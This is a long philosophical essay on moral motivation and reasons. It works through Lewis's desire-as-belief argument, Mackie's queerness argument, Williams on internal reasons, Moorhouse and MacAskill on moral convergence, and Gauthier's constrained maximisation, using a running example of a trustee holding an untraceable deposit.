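Lewis thought he could use decision theory to refute one kind of anti-Humeanism, the *desire-as-belief thesis*. According to this thesis, a rational person desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Let *A* be the proposition that the trustee returns the deposit, and *G* the proposition that returning it is good. If we measure desire on a scale from 0 to 1, the thesis is that her desire for *A* equals P(*G*), the probability she gives to *G*.

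A rational person should satisfy this equation whatever she learns. If she learns *A*, that she will return the deposit, her desire for *A* should then equal P(*G* | *A*), the probability of *G* given *A*. Lewis also assumed *Invariance*, the principle that learning *A* doesn't change how much one desires *A*. So P(*G*) must equal P(*G* | *A*), which means that *A* and *G* are independent.

But new information can make *A* and *G* dependent. Suppose she starts with four equally likely worlds. Then a reliable friend tells her "*A* or *G*", which rules out the world in which she keeps the deposit and returning it would not have been good.

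| World | Before | After learning "*A* or *G*" |
|---|---|---|
| She returns it, and returning is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She returns it, and returning is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She keeps it, and returning would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She keeps it, and returning would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Probability of *G*** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **Probability of *G* given *A*** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

After the friend's news, the thesis sets her desire to return the deposit at 2/3. If she then learned that she will return it, the thesis would set her desire at 1/2, but Invariance requires it to stay at 2/3. So she can't always satisfy the thesis if she updates her beliefs in the standard way.

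Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that Lewis meant this result to cover besires as well, and that it still holds if desire is only proportional to the probability of goodness. But it doesn't apply to an anti-Humean who claims only that a moral belief brings *some* motivation, of no particular strength. Internalists usually claim no more than that, and neither Nagel nor McDowell needs a formula for the motive's strength.

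Critics have mostly attacked Invariance or the way Lewis treats *G*. In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), Bradley and Stefánsson argue that Invariance conflicts with the decision theory Lewis used, in which the desirability of something is roughly how much you would welcome the news of it. If you are almost certain to survive the day, learning that you will won't excite you, though learning that you won't would devastate you. So as a good thing becomes more certain, its desirability falls towards neutral. Lewis defended Invariance by assuming that each complete possibility includes the truth about how good it is, but Bradley and Stefánsson think that anti-Humeans needn't accept this assumption.

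Bradley and Stefánsson reject the simple thesis anyway. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so on the simple thesis your desire to save her must be close to 1. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, but no probability can be close to 2. The thesis therefore needs degrees of goodness. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness, which Humeans and anti-Humeans can both accept. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, argues that this too leads to triviality when combined with three other reasonable conditions. Bradley and Stefánsson think Broome's proposal is consistent if the content of claims about value can vary.

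Hájek and Pettit respond similarly. If "returning it is good" means something like "I approve of returning it", then its meaning depends on the speaker's state of mind. The friend's news may change what *G* is, so 2/3 might no longer be the right number. Lewis thought this kind of reply succeeds too easily, because nothing that shifts in this way deserves to be called objective goodness. The reply also makes disagreement puzzling, since two people arguing about the deposit would each be reporting their own attitude. It is more attractive for "right", if the right act is the one that does best given the agent's own information. People with different information can still disagree about many things.

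Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that Lewis drew the diagram wrongly. If the desire-as-belief thesis is true, the probability of *G* just is the probability that things turn out well given *A*, so learning *A* can't change it. Campbell admits that Lewis could rely on his earlier proof that no proposition can play this role in general, but considers that proof controversial. Lewis did not rule out one form of anti-Humeanism, in which everyone's desires track the probability of a single objective good. A strong moral realist might welcome its implication that rational agents who start with the same beliefs and get the same evidence will want the same things.

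The thesis is about what rationality requires, so even a perfect proof of it wouldn't establish how minds work. Smith, a Humean, accepts that rationality might require people with certain beliefs to have certain desires. He only denies that having the beliefs guarantees having the desires.

### Taking the motive out

Suppose an engineer can alter the trustee's mind. On the Humean view, the trustee's desire to do right and his belief that he ought to return the deposit are separate, so the engineer can delete the desire and leave the belief alone. The trustee would still give the apprentices correct advice about deposits, but he would start keeping the deposits left with him. If Svavarsdóttir is right, the engineer may have to delete more than one desire, because the trustee's concern for the heirs may have become independent of the wish to be moral that produced it. Smith would call the altered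 trustee irrational. Noncognitivists can be Humeans too, but on their view deleting the desire would also remove the moral judgment, leaving only beliefs about plain facts, such as who the heirs are.

If the trustee's moral belief is a besire, the engineer can't do this. She could replace it with a state that makes him say the same things, but he would no longer have the belief. If Nagel is right, she could delete the desire to find the heirs, but the trustee would get it back as soon as he thought about whose money it was, unless she also damaged his ability to respond to reasons. If McDowell is right, she would have to change how the trustee sees the situation, so he would lose some moral knowledge.

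Bromwich mentions an intermediate position, that a belief might consist of many dispositions and survive the loss of a few. On this view, a trustee who had lost only the disposition to act might still believe. She doesn't adopt this position, for much the same reason that she objects to conditional internalism.

Competition can alter agents too, though nobody chooses the changes. Suppose moral understanding is good for business because clients want advice from trustees who can tell right from wrong. On the Humean view, trustees could profit by keeping that understanding while losing the motive to act on it. On the anti-Humean view, the two go together, so demand for good advice would help preserve honesty, unless clients were equally happy with a convincing imitation of moral understanding.

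## Would moral truth matter if it moved no one?

The engineer's altered trustee knows that the deposit belongs to the heirs and keeps it anyway. J. L. Mackie thought that if there were real moral truths, nobody could know them and behave like that. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he used Plato's theory of Forms to show what objective values would have to be like (the passage is reprinted in Peped's *Extract 8*, 2017). In Plato's theory, the Forms, including the Form of the Good, are eternal and exist outside anyone's mind. Anyone who comes to know the Good learns what to do and does it, however much he was inclined to do something else. Plato would trust the philosopher-kings of his *Republic* with unchecked power because their education has acquainted them with the Good and they need no further motive.

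Mackie called this combination of directing and moving people *objective prescriptivity*. *Lecture 2* (2018), a handout from a Harvard metaethics course, sets out his "argument from queerness" alongside the case against phlogiston, a substance that chemists once supposed all flammable things contained and gave off when they burned. Nothing of that kind exists, so there is no phlogiston. Likewise:

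1. If there were moral values, they would be objectively prescriptive.
2. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.
3. So there are no moral values.

Step 1 is a claim about what moral words mean. Mackie supported step 2 by arguing that such values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe, and that we would need a special faculty to detect them. On this reading, talk of wrongness is like talk of unicorns. (*Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes the reading and argues that he was no kind of moral nihilist.)

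A fact that motivated everyone who noticed it, whatever they wanted, would be strange, but a fact that counts against an act is less strange if people can notice it and ignore it. How strange moral values would be therefore depends largely on whether they must motivate the people who notice them.

### Authority without a guarantee

Most realists deny that moral facts necessarily motivate the people who grasp them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a realist can accept that someone grasps a moral fact and remains unmoved, because she is momentarily irrational or because something lasting in her make-up blocks the motive. Shafer-Landau's *A Defense of Motivational Externalism* (2000) goes further and rejects the necessary link between moral judgment and motive.

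Derek Parfit distinguished the reasons that move us from normative reasons, which count in favour of what we do. In *Reasons and motivation* (1997), he imagines jumping into a canal without noticing that it is frozen. The ice was a reason not to jump, but it couldn't move him because he didn't know about it. Ignorance explains the missing motive in this easy case, but the trustee isn't ignorant. In *Normativity* (2006), Parfit accepts that our beliefs about what we ought to do must motivate us if we are to be fully rational in practical matters. But he thinks it is a mistake to conclude that a fact about what we ought to do is a fact about motives. On this view, the unmoved trustee is not fully rational, but he still ought to do the same thing.

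David Enoch defends "robust" realism, the view that there are objective, irreducibly normative truths, as Sepielli describes it in *Taking Morality Seriously*, a review of Enoch's 2011 book of the same name. In 3:AM Magazine's *shameless realism goes robust*, Enoch allowed that a fully rational person might respond negatively to every wrong act, but denied that the act's wrongness *consists* in the rationality of that response.

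Critics reply that moral facts of this sort would make no difference. R. M. Hare asked his readers to imagine two worlds where people care about the same things, one with values built into it and one in which those values have been annihilated. He could see no difference between them. Hare meant this as an argument against objective values in general, but it seems especially awkward for values that needn't move anyone.

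Parfit recounts how Hare responded to a young Swiss guest who had read Camus and concluded that nothing matters. Hare persuaded him that to say something matters is only to express somebody's concern for it. Since the guest was concerned about several things, he couldn't sincerely say that nothing mattered. Parfit thinks Hare overlooked another sense of the word, in which suffering does matter and saying so doesn't merely report or express our concern.

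Mackie also thought that Hare's worlds differ, although he believed we live in the one without objective values. In the world with objective values, he thought, something validates some of people's concerns, and people can acquire a new concern merely by finding something out. In ours, a new concern requires a new feeling. Realists who deny that moral knowledge guarantees motivation can still say that objective values validate some concerns. But on their view, discovering a moral truth produces a new concern only in some people, such as those who already want to do whatever turns out to be right.

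### What "matter" could mean

Moral truth might matter by making acts right or wrong, by giving agents reasons, or by changing what happens.

Moral truth can make acts wrong without moving anybody. A will can be valid even if the executor ignores it, and refusing to return a deposit can be wrong even in a town where nobody minds. Someone who accepts Mackie's first step has to deny this, but realists dispute that step.

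It is more controversial whether a moral truth that moves no one gives agents reasons to act. If reasons internalism is true, it does not. Even a trustee who has such a reason may not find that it settles what to do. Parfit distinguishes "What should I do?", which may have a true answer that other people can give, from "What shall I do?", which only a decision answers. The trustee can answer the first question correctly without having answered the second. Similarly, *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) suggests that knowing what one ought to do may be neither necessary nor sufficient for settling what to do.

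Hayward lists philosophers who have asked why anyone should care about special properties of rightness and wrongness, or what authority such properties have over us. *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?* concedes that it would be odd to add the abstract property of goodness to a list of what matters in life, next to happiness and love, and concludes that we shouldn't make a fetish of such properties. On this view, the trustee should care about the heirs, and the wrongness of keeping their money marks that concern as the correct response. This is a good account of what honest people attend to. It gives no motive to a trustee who cares about neither the wrongness nor the heirs, but realists don't claim to provide one.

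It is harder still for moral truth to matter by changing what happens. In Enoch's view, moral truths cause nothing, even in a town of saints. The saints return deposits because they believe they ought to, and Björnsson and Francén Olinder object in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism* that whatever explains why a moral judgment seems plausible to us does so whether or not the judgment is true. Enoch answers that evolution favoured the belief that survival is good, and survival is good, so belief and truth roughly match. This explains the match without giving the truth any influence. A realist who identifies wrongness with a natural feature such as harm can say that wrongness has effects, but the harm would have them whether or not anyone recognised it as wrong.

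Enoch thinks we can be justified in believing in moral truths even if they cause nothing. He argues that we can't deliberate without assuming normative truths, because someone who deliberates, rather than just picking, is looking for the option that makes most sense. Björnsson and Francén Olinder ask why a person couldn't rationally deliberate about some other question instead. The unmoved trustee apparently does, since he carefully works out which choice will leave him richer.

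Moral truth can change the world only through people who believe it and care. How many such people would it take?

### Widespread, accurate and motivational

Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill address this question in the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*. They start by assuming that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. A future could be far better than the present and still miss most of that value because it lacked a few crucial components. People might nevertheless reach a future in that narrow range if they came to agree on which futures it contained and wanted to bring one about.

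Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", or WAM-convergence. It is widespread if it includes most people with power, accurate if they correctly understand what makes the future good, and motivational if that understanding significantly moves them to pursue it. They ask whether it would happen under reasonably good conditions, where nothing (such as an irreversible early decision) has already put the best futures out of reach. If so, even a world dictator might be fairly safe, because he would learn what was good and come to want it. A surprising number of readers of their drafts believed this.

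The motivation has to be *de dicto*, a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. People don't yet know what is best, so those who want only particular things will stop once they have them, or keep pursuing them past the point where they are best. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You might suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would spend the money on someone else, because you could no longer justify giving your partner special importance. Most people would buy the present anyway. They would also probably choose advisers as politicians do, to help them carry out their worldview rather than to tell them it is mistaken.

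Meeting this requirement takes only a motive that changes when the moral judgment does. Copp's disposition to want whatever one believes is right would supply that motive without the general desire to do what is right, which Smith calls a fetish.

People who don't care about the good may still bring it about if their own interests depend on it. Trade has made humanity much richer, though few people were aiming for that. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that self-interest tracks the good closely enough. People might, for example, profit from creating digital servants with bad lives. People also tend to produce less of something when they want it only as a means than when they want it for its own sake. Someone who wants books in order to be well-read will own fewer than someone who wants as many books as possible.

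### Avoiding the truth, or learning it and carrying on

If moral realism is true, the moral truth doesn't depend on what people happen to want. Moorhouse and MacAskill infer that it would probably strike most people as weird, even alien, and would require them to do things they don't want to do. They therefore predict that people will avoid the truth if moral beliefs motivate them, and be indifferent to it if such beliefs don't.

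The prediction that agents will avoid learning moral truths requires moral beliefs to be strongly motivating, and ordinary internalism doesn't imply that they are. A trustee who expected only a weak motive to return the deposit would have little reason to avoid learning that he should. He could learn the truth and keep the deposit anyway, as an unmoved trustee would if externalism were true. So whether agents avoid the truth or ignore it depends more on the strength of the motive than on whether internalism is true.

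To avoid a truth, people also need some idea of what it is. A trustee who leaves a letter unopened in case it names the heirs already suspects that he owes somebody money. If judgments motivate, suspicions presumably do too, a little. An alien truth would be harder to avoid because nobody could tell in advance which inquiries led to it, so people would have to avoid open-ended moral inquiry altogether. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that many would do something close to this, by allowing only reflection that couldn't disturb a favourite starting point, such as a religion.

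Competition could produce the same result even if no one deliberately avoided the truth. Suppose every trustee who thinks seriously about deposits concludes that he must return them, and does so. A trustee who never thinks about the matter keeps them and grows richer. Apprentices who copy the richer trustees will then copy the ones who never think about it, and the town will lose both its moral knowledge and its honesty.

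The other prediction, that people will learn the truth and carry on as before, fits the behavior of people who agree that they ought to give to charity but don't, though some of them may agree only out of politeness. Better advice might not help much either. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that an argument that would persuade you after millions of years of reflection might not persuade you now. They compare explaining such an argument to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. You could take a wise adviser's word for it, but only if you already wanted to defer to such advice.

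But great wealth might make even a weak moral motive effective. Suppose a woman's satisfaction from spending *c* on herself is the natural logarithm of *c*, so that one more unit adds about 1/*c*. Each unit she spends on doing good adds 0.001, however much she has already spent. Up to a wealth of 1,000, she spends everything on herself. With 1,000,000, she still spends 1,000 on herself and gives away the remaining 99.9%. Her moral motive is no stronger, but beyond 1,000, another unit spent on herself adds less than 0.001.

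But she may have other desires that never run out. If she also likes owning galaxies, and each unit she spends on them adds 0.002, she will spend 500 on herself, everything else on galaxies and nothing on doing good, however rich she becomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who might collect galaxies or want ever more shrines to themselves. They estimate that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion would yield at a 5% return. They treat this as weak evidence that much greater wealth wouldn't make people much more generous. Calling the evidence weak seems right, since today's billionaires may still have plenty of things they want to buy.

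### Paying the unmoved

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a motivated minority offers more hope than general agreement. If a small fraction of people, perhaps as few as one in a million, learned the moral truth and wanted to spend most of their resources on it, they could buy what they care about from people who don't mind selling. Similarly, a collector who badly wants Roman coins that show Julius Caesar can end up with most of them, though he owns very little of the world's wealth. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, describes a possible future in which environmentalists control the Earth while utilitarians spread joy to distant galaxies, so that each group gets most of what it wants.

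An honest minority in the town of trustees could pay keepers to return deposits. A deposit is worth 2 to its keeper and 4 to its owner, so a keeper who returns it for a payment of 3 gains 1, and the owner gets back something worth 4. But the payer must know who holds deposits and whether they return them, and in the original case nobody can trace either. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligent AI could make iron-clad contracts possible, which would remove one obstacle to such trades.

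Such bargains also invite threats. Once people know that someone will pay to protect deposits, a trustee can demand money for not burning letters that are worthless to him. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Alice doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does care, hands over some of his resources. The threat wouldn't work on someone who knew as well as Bob that cruelty was wrong but didn't care. People with the correct moral view may also be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat. In this situation, the competitive disadvantage comes from moral motivation rather than moral knowledge.

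Trade may also fail if the unmoved majority want unlimited resources for themselves, because then they would trade away little for a small return. It may fail if a few people hold all the power. If ten rulers were drawn at random from a population in which one person in a million had the right values and motives, the chance that at least one ruler had them would be about 1 in 100,000. A majority could also ban what the minority values most.

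MacAskill's personal guess is that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is 5–10% of what it could be. He once guessed below 1%, and he attributes much of the increase to the arguments about trade.

### Moral knowledge among the unmoved

Now suppose that the motivated minority is gone too, so everyone knows the moral truth and nobody cares about it. People could still blame wrongdoers accurately. Blaming takes some motive, but an heir who has discovered the theft would have one, since she wants her money back. Her neighbours might shun the trustee for fear of being next. Because they share her moral knowledge, she could predict which complaints they were likely to recognise. A false moral code would work just as well if everybody shared it. The code's truth would help only if it made the code easier to agree on, perhaps because the arguments for it were better.

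Agents unmoved by moral truth could also make rules. Selfish trustees would vote to hire inspectors, because all of them do better if everyone returns deposits than if everyone keeps them. A trustee gains 2 by keeping a deposit, so if inspectors catch one keeper in four, a fine of more than 8 makes returning it more profitable. Rules may even create motives. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe how the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, after its president announced a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. But pressure can presumably produce sincere support for bad rules too.

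Self-interested rules and bargains mainly protect those who can complain, vote or retaliate. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that past progress against discrimination happened because its victims organised and spoke up for themselves. The roughly 200 million chickens that people kill every day can't do that, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain. The unmoved might all know precisely what they owed to such beings, but none would have a selfish motive to enforce it. The heirs in the deposit case are hardly better off, since they don't know they have anything to complain about.

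## Does an agent shaped by competition have a reason to be moral?

A trustee may know what he owes to heirs who will never complain, yet feel no inclination to pay them. He might still have a reason to pay, since people often have reasons to do things they don't want to do. Here, "reason" means a normative reason, one that counts in favour of an act, rather than a motive that explains it. Philosophers disagree about how closely an agent's reasons depend on its motives. If the dependence is close, competition that removes a motive can also remove a reason.

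### Reasoning from the motives one has

Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of a close link between reasons and desires in *Internal and external reasons*. He starts with a simple model, in which a person has a reason to do something if doing it would satisfy one of his desires, and then refines it to account for false beliefs. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and thinks the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. He believes he has a reason to mix the contents with tonic and drink it, but he has none. A false belief can also hide a reason. If a trustee was devoted to the dead owner of a deposit but wrongly believes that the owner despised his heirs, the trustee has a reason he doesn't know about to return the deposit to them.

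Deliberation also involves more than finding means to ends. A person can work out how to satisfy two desires by satisfying one of them first, or decide what would make for an entertaining evening. He can imagine an outcome in more detail and stop wanting it, or start wanting something new. He deliberates from what Williams calls his "subjective motivational set", or *S*, which contains desires but also loyalties, emotional reactions, projects and habits of evaluation, many of which may be unselfish. A person has an *internal* reason to act only if sound deliberation could lead from his *S* to a motive for the act. An *external* reason would apply to him whatever his *S* contained.

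The main example comes from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he must join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his *S* would lead him to enlist. His family wouldn't withdraw their claim if they learned this, so they must think he has an external reason. Williams argues against them roughly as follows:

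1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be possible for him to enlist for that reason, so that it helps to explain what he does.
2. The family think their claim is true even though Owen has no motive to enlist. Its truth therefore can't explain his enlisting by itself, though his coming to believe it might.
3. If he came to believe it, he would gain a motive. A moving speech could have that effect, but the family need him to gain the motive by thinking correctly.
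4. Correct thinking has to start from motives he already has. If it could take him from those to enlisting, he had an internal reason all along. If it couldn't, he has nothing to reason from.

Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else, such as that things would be better if Owen enlisted. He admits that there is no sharp line between rational deliberation and conversion, so it is vague which reasons people have. But he doesn't think this vagueness supports the Wingraves' claim that Owen has a reason to enlist.

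A trustee might want only for as many apprentices as possible to carry on his habits. He has reasons to seem kind and to return any deposit that someone might trace. But nobody can trace the deposit in his safe, and keeping it would pay for another apprentice. Better information wouldn't change his mind, because he has made no mistake about the facts. He can imagine the heirs' disappointment in detail, but nothing in his motivational set (Williams's *S*) makes it matter to him. On Williams's account, he has no reason to return the deposit.

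People like the spreader must be very rare. When we tell a man who denies caring about his health that he has a reason to take his medicine, we usually suspect that at some level he wants to be well. Williams stresses that we seldom know that someone would still lack a motive after deliberating, so it makes sense to keep arguing with most people who seem not to care.

An agent shaped by competition need not want to win it, just as a parent can care for a sick child without wanting descendants. A trustee who is revolted by cheating has a reason to return an untraceable deposit, even though honest trustees are losing ground to those who keep deposits. On Williams's account, competition affects what agents have reason to do by affecting what they care about. If trustees who keep deposits train more and more of the apprentices, the town will have fewer trustees with a reason to be honest.

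### Whether reason could supply the motive

Many philosophers find it hard to accept that the spreader has no reason at all to return the deposit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), the difficulty comes from three attractive claims that can't all be true:

- Some acts are wrong for any agent, whatever he wants.
- If an act is wrong for an agent, he has a reason not to do it.
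- An agent has a reason to do something only if it would serve one of his desires.

Returning the deposit would serve none of the spreader's desires, so he has no reason to return it. It follows that keeping it isn't wrong for him, although it was supposed to be wrong for everyone.

Christine Korsgaard denies that reasons depend on desires in this way. In *Skepticism about practical reason* (1986), she agrees with Williams that a reason must be capable of moving a rational person, but she points out that people aren't always rational. A patient who wants to recover, and knows that the medicine would cure him, may be too depressed to take it, but he still has a reason to take it. Likewise, a trustee may be unmoved because he is failing to be rational, so the fact that he is unmoved doesn't show that he has no reason.

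Korsgaard concludes that doubts about whether reason can move people must rest on doubts about what reason requires. If reason requires only that we pursue our ends efficiently, the spreader complies perfectly. If it also requires us to respect other people's property, a rational agent would be moved to respect it, whatever else he wanted. Williams's fourth step assumes the point in dispute, that correct thinking has no moral requirements of its own.

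This blocks Williams's argument, but it doesn't show that the spreader is irrational. Korsgaard still has to show that reason has moral content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that agents are rational only if they are consistently motivated by general principles, which make up their conception of their practical identity. The spreader might always follow the principle "do whatever leaves more apprentices with my habits." Kant would object that not everyone could live by that principle, but the spreader doesn't want everyone to, and would much prefer that other trustees be honest. Korsgaard needs to explain why this makes him irrational and not merely unfair. *Practical reason and the requirements of internalism* similarly argues that her reading of the link between reasons and motives begs important questions against Humeans about what "rationality" means.

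Michael Smith tries to reach a similar result without Kant. He thinks that if all agents were fully informed and resolved the conflicts among their desires, they would end up wanting the same things, so what they have reason to do wouldn't depend on the desires they started with. Richard Joyce accepts the method but denies that agents would converge, because their final desires depend on their initial ones. The spreader, who has only one basic desire and therefore no conflicts to resolve, is a hard case for Smith. Even if all humans did converge, the explanation might be their common ancestry, and their convergence would then tell us little about agents with a different history.

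Realists who believe in external reasons can deny that reasons must connect with the agent's motives. On their view, the heirs' ownership is a reason to return the deposit, and the spreader fails to respond to it. Williams thinks that such claims amount to accusing the agent of irrationality, and that the accusation is "bluff". But a realist can reply that someone may be insensitive to a reason without being inconsistent or bad at reasoning. This reply makes external reasons less mysterious, but also less useful for persuading anyone.

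The best case for external reasons, which don't depend on the agent's motives, may come from outside morality. Parfit imagines a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. If the man isn't confused about anything, and no deliberation would make him care, Williams's account implies that he has no reason to prefer mild pain on Wednesday to agony on Tuesday. Williams accepts a similar result about people who have no interest in what they need. It is consistent to accept these verdicts, but someone who finds them absurd already believes in external reasons, and has no general ground for denying that the spreader has one.

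### Wrong, but not irrational

Philippa Foot held that some acts are wrong whatever the agent wants, but denied that he always has a reason to avoid them. In a 1972 paper she compared morality with etiquette. A rule about how to answer an invitation applies to people who think etiquette is silly, but it doesn't follow that they have a reason to obey it. Foot thought moral requirements likewise give reasons to people who care about justice or the suffering of others. On her view, the spreader does wrong by keeping the deposit but has no reason to give it back.

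Some feared that giving up the idea that reason requires morality would destroy it. Foot answered that people can be devoted to justice without believing that reason compels them. That's true, and many people are. But if morality relies on volunteers, it matters whether competition reduces their number, and Foot's argument doesn't show that it won't.

Sharon Street holds that a person's reasons follow from his own values together with the ordinary facts. Critics raise the case of an idealised Caligula who wants above all to torture people, knows all the relevant facts and has no conflicting values. Street accepts that he would have a reason to torture people, but argues that no actual human is likely to be so coherent, and that his having this reason would seem less counterintuitive if we imagined him in full and vivid detail.

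The first answer works well for humans. The historical Caligula presumably wanted friends, safety and admiration as well as other people's pain, so he had other desires to reason from. The answer is much less reassuring about agents in general, because selection could produce a simple agent with a single aim and nothing to conflict with it. The second answer relies on our reaction to a creature that is very difficult to imagine, and readers who still find the verdict repugnant can reasonably count that against Street's view.

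Even if Williams, Foot or Street is right and an agent has no reason to behave better, we can still criticise it in many ways. Williams mentions that we can call someone inconsiderate, cruel or selfish, and say that things would be a lot nicer if he were different. We can also say that the agent is dangerous and, on Foot's view, that it acts wrongly. The heirs can sue the spreader and the neighbours can stop dealing with him, since their reasons depend on what *they* care about. They just can't fairly call him irrational, and Williams thinks irrationality isn't usually what is wrong with egoists anyway.

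Giving up the accusation of irrationality may matter less than it seems, because an agent unmoved by the wrongness of keeping a deposit might be equally unmoved by its irrationality. Whether the spreader is irrational still affects what argument can achieve. If Korsgaard is right, he has made a mistake that better thinking would correct, so there is some point in reasoning with him. But if Williams is right, there may be no fault in his thinking, and his neighbours would do better to change his motives or secure their money.

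Williams also denies that it is irrational to be honest out of a sense of fairness. A person with that sense may argue that somebody has to contribute to a shared benefit, that there is no reason to exempt anyone in particular, and that everybody should therefore contribute. Williams says we have reason to encourage such motives in others, if only because we have them ourselves.

### The sensible knave

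So far the spreader's own aim has given him no reason to be honest when nobody is watching. David Gauthier thought it could give him one. Gauthier's opponent is the "sensible knave" from Hume's *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). The knave agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but thinks the wisest man follows the rule and takes advantage of the exceptions. He would return every deposit that anyone might trace, and keep the one in his safe, which nobody could trace.

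Hume admitted that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that convinces him. He pointed out that knaves tend to get greedy and give themselves away, and that an honest person has peace of mind. The first point applies only to incompetent knaves. The second assumes that the knave would enjoy a clear conscience more than the money, but the spreader wouldn't.

Gauthier replies in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that the knave overlooks how other people respond to his character. The knave is a *straightforward maximiser*, who always takes the option that is best for him. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people he expects to cooperate, and otherwise protects himself. If people can detect these dispositions, even imperfectly, they will refuse to cooperate with the knave, and he will miss bargains that the constrained maximiser gets.

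Whether he loses by this depends on how well people detect each other's dispositions. In the deposit game, each player gets 4 if both return the property and 2 if both keep it. If only one keeps it, he gets 6 and the other gets 0. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the town and *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other when they meet. Let *q* be the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one into returning his property. In every other case, both keep.

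- A constrained maximiser meets another with probability *r*. If they recognise each other, he gets 4 instead of 2. With probability 1 − *r* he meets a straightforward maximiser, who may fool him and leave him with 0 instead of 2. On average he gets 2 + 2*rp* − 2(1 − *r*)*q*.
- A straightforward maximiser gets 6 instead of 2 whenever he fools a constrained one. On average he gets 2 + 4*rq*.

The constrained maximiser does better if 2*rp* − 2(1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 4*rq*. Dividing by 2 and moving the terms in *q* to one side gives *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, so the condition is

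*p*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*.

| Share of constrained maximisers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 11 |
| 1/4 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 3 |
| 9/10 | about 2.1 |

Suppose constrained maximisers recognise each other 60% of the time and straightforward maximisers fool them 10% of the time, so that *p*/*q* is 6. If half the town is constrained, constrained maximisers average 2.5 and straightforward ones average 2.2. If only a tenth is constrained, the averages are 1.94 and 2.04. The two dispositions do equally well when *r*, the constrained share of the town, is 1/5. Below that share, constrained maximisers meet each other too rarely to make up for being fooled.

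So the argument can't persuade the first honest trustee in a town of knaves. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) raises a deeper problem, contending that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. The formula treats *r* as a fixed number, which makes sense if the others will carry on as they are. But if all of them are choosing their dispositions too, *r* depends on their choices, so nobody can take it as given when deciding. If everyone expects the rest to be knaves, each does best by being a knave.

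### A good disguise

The right-hand side of the condition is above 2 whenever the town contains any straightforward maximisers. So if knaves pass for honest at least half as often as honest trustees recognise each other, they do better whatever the mix. When *p* is 0.6, *q* is 0.3 and half the town is constrained, the constrained trustees average 2.3 and the knaves 2.6. A perfect imitator, who is taken for honest as often as an honest trustee is, would average 3.2 in the same town.

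One of Parfit's objections to Gauthier, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), is that we would do even better if we appeared trustworthy but were really out for ourselves. Gauthier replied that people are "translucent", so their intentions sometimes show while they negotiate. He later gave up the claim that we can't deceive others and suggested that the benefits of promising sincerely would still outweigh the disadvantages. Parfit asks what those benefits could be if insincere promises work equally well. Gauthier might appeal, like Hume, to peace of mind, but Parfit thinks that isn't enough.

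Perhaps competition could make it easier to tell how agents will behave. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* argues that this cannot be justified by the development of physical features that signal behaviour. One difficulty is that a visible mark of honesty would be even more valuable to a dishonest agent. The economist Robert Frank's evolutionary model avoids this by making the mark hard to fake. Complete transparency is also a problem, because if one trustee resolves to do whatever the other does, and the other resolves to do the opposite, no pair of actions carries out both plans. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* therefore proposes a form of partial transparency, which produces conditional cooperation.

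Gauthier's argument also gives an agent reason to be moral only toward people whose cooperation is worth having. While the owner was alive, he could choose his trustee, so a reputation for honesty would have attracted his business. The heirs had no part in the bargain and can't refuse to deal with anyone over property they don't know about.

### A useful disposition and a costly act

Suppose that detection is good enough for honest trustees to do better, and a trustee becomes sincerely honest for that reason. He is then given an untraceable deposit. Gauthier thinks returning it is rational, because an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is in one's interest to have. Parfit agrees that acquiring the disposition may be rational, but denies that this makes acting on it rational.

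He tests the claim with threats instead of promises. You and I are on a desert island, and each can see the other's intentions. You try to enslave me by threatening to set off a bomb, so I make myself into someone who ignores threats. This is the best disposition for me, since there is no point in threatening a person who won't respond. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. If an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire, it is rational for me to refuse, even though I will die.

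Gauthier first accepted this conclusion. He later held that one needn't stick to a disposition that has made one's life worse. Parfit therefore adds to the case that the disposition saved my life some time ago, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has still done me more good than harm, so I should keep the coconut on the revised view too. Parfit suggests that Gauthier should require the disposition to be in my interest *now*.

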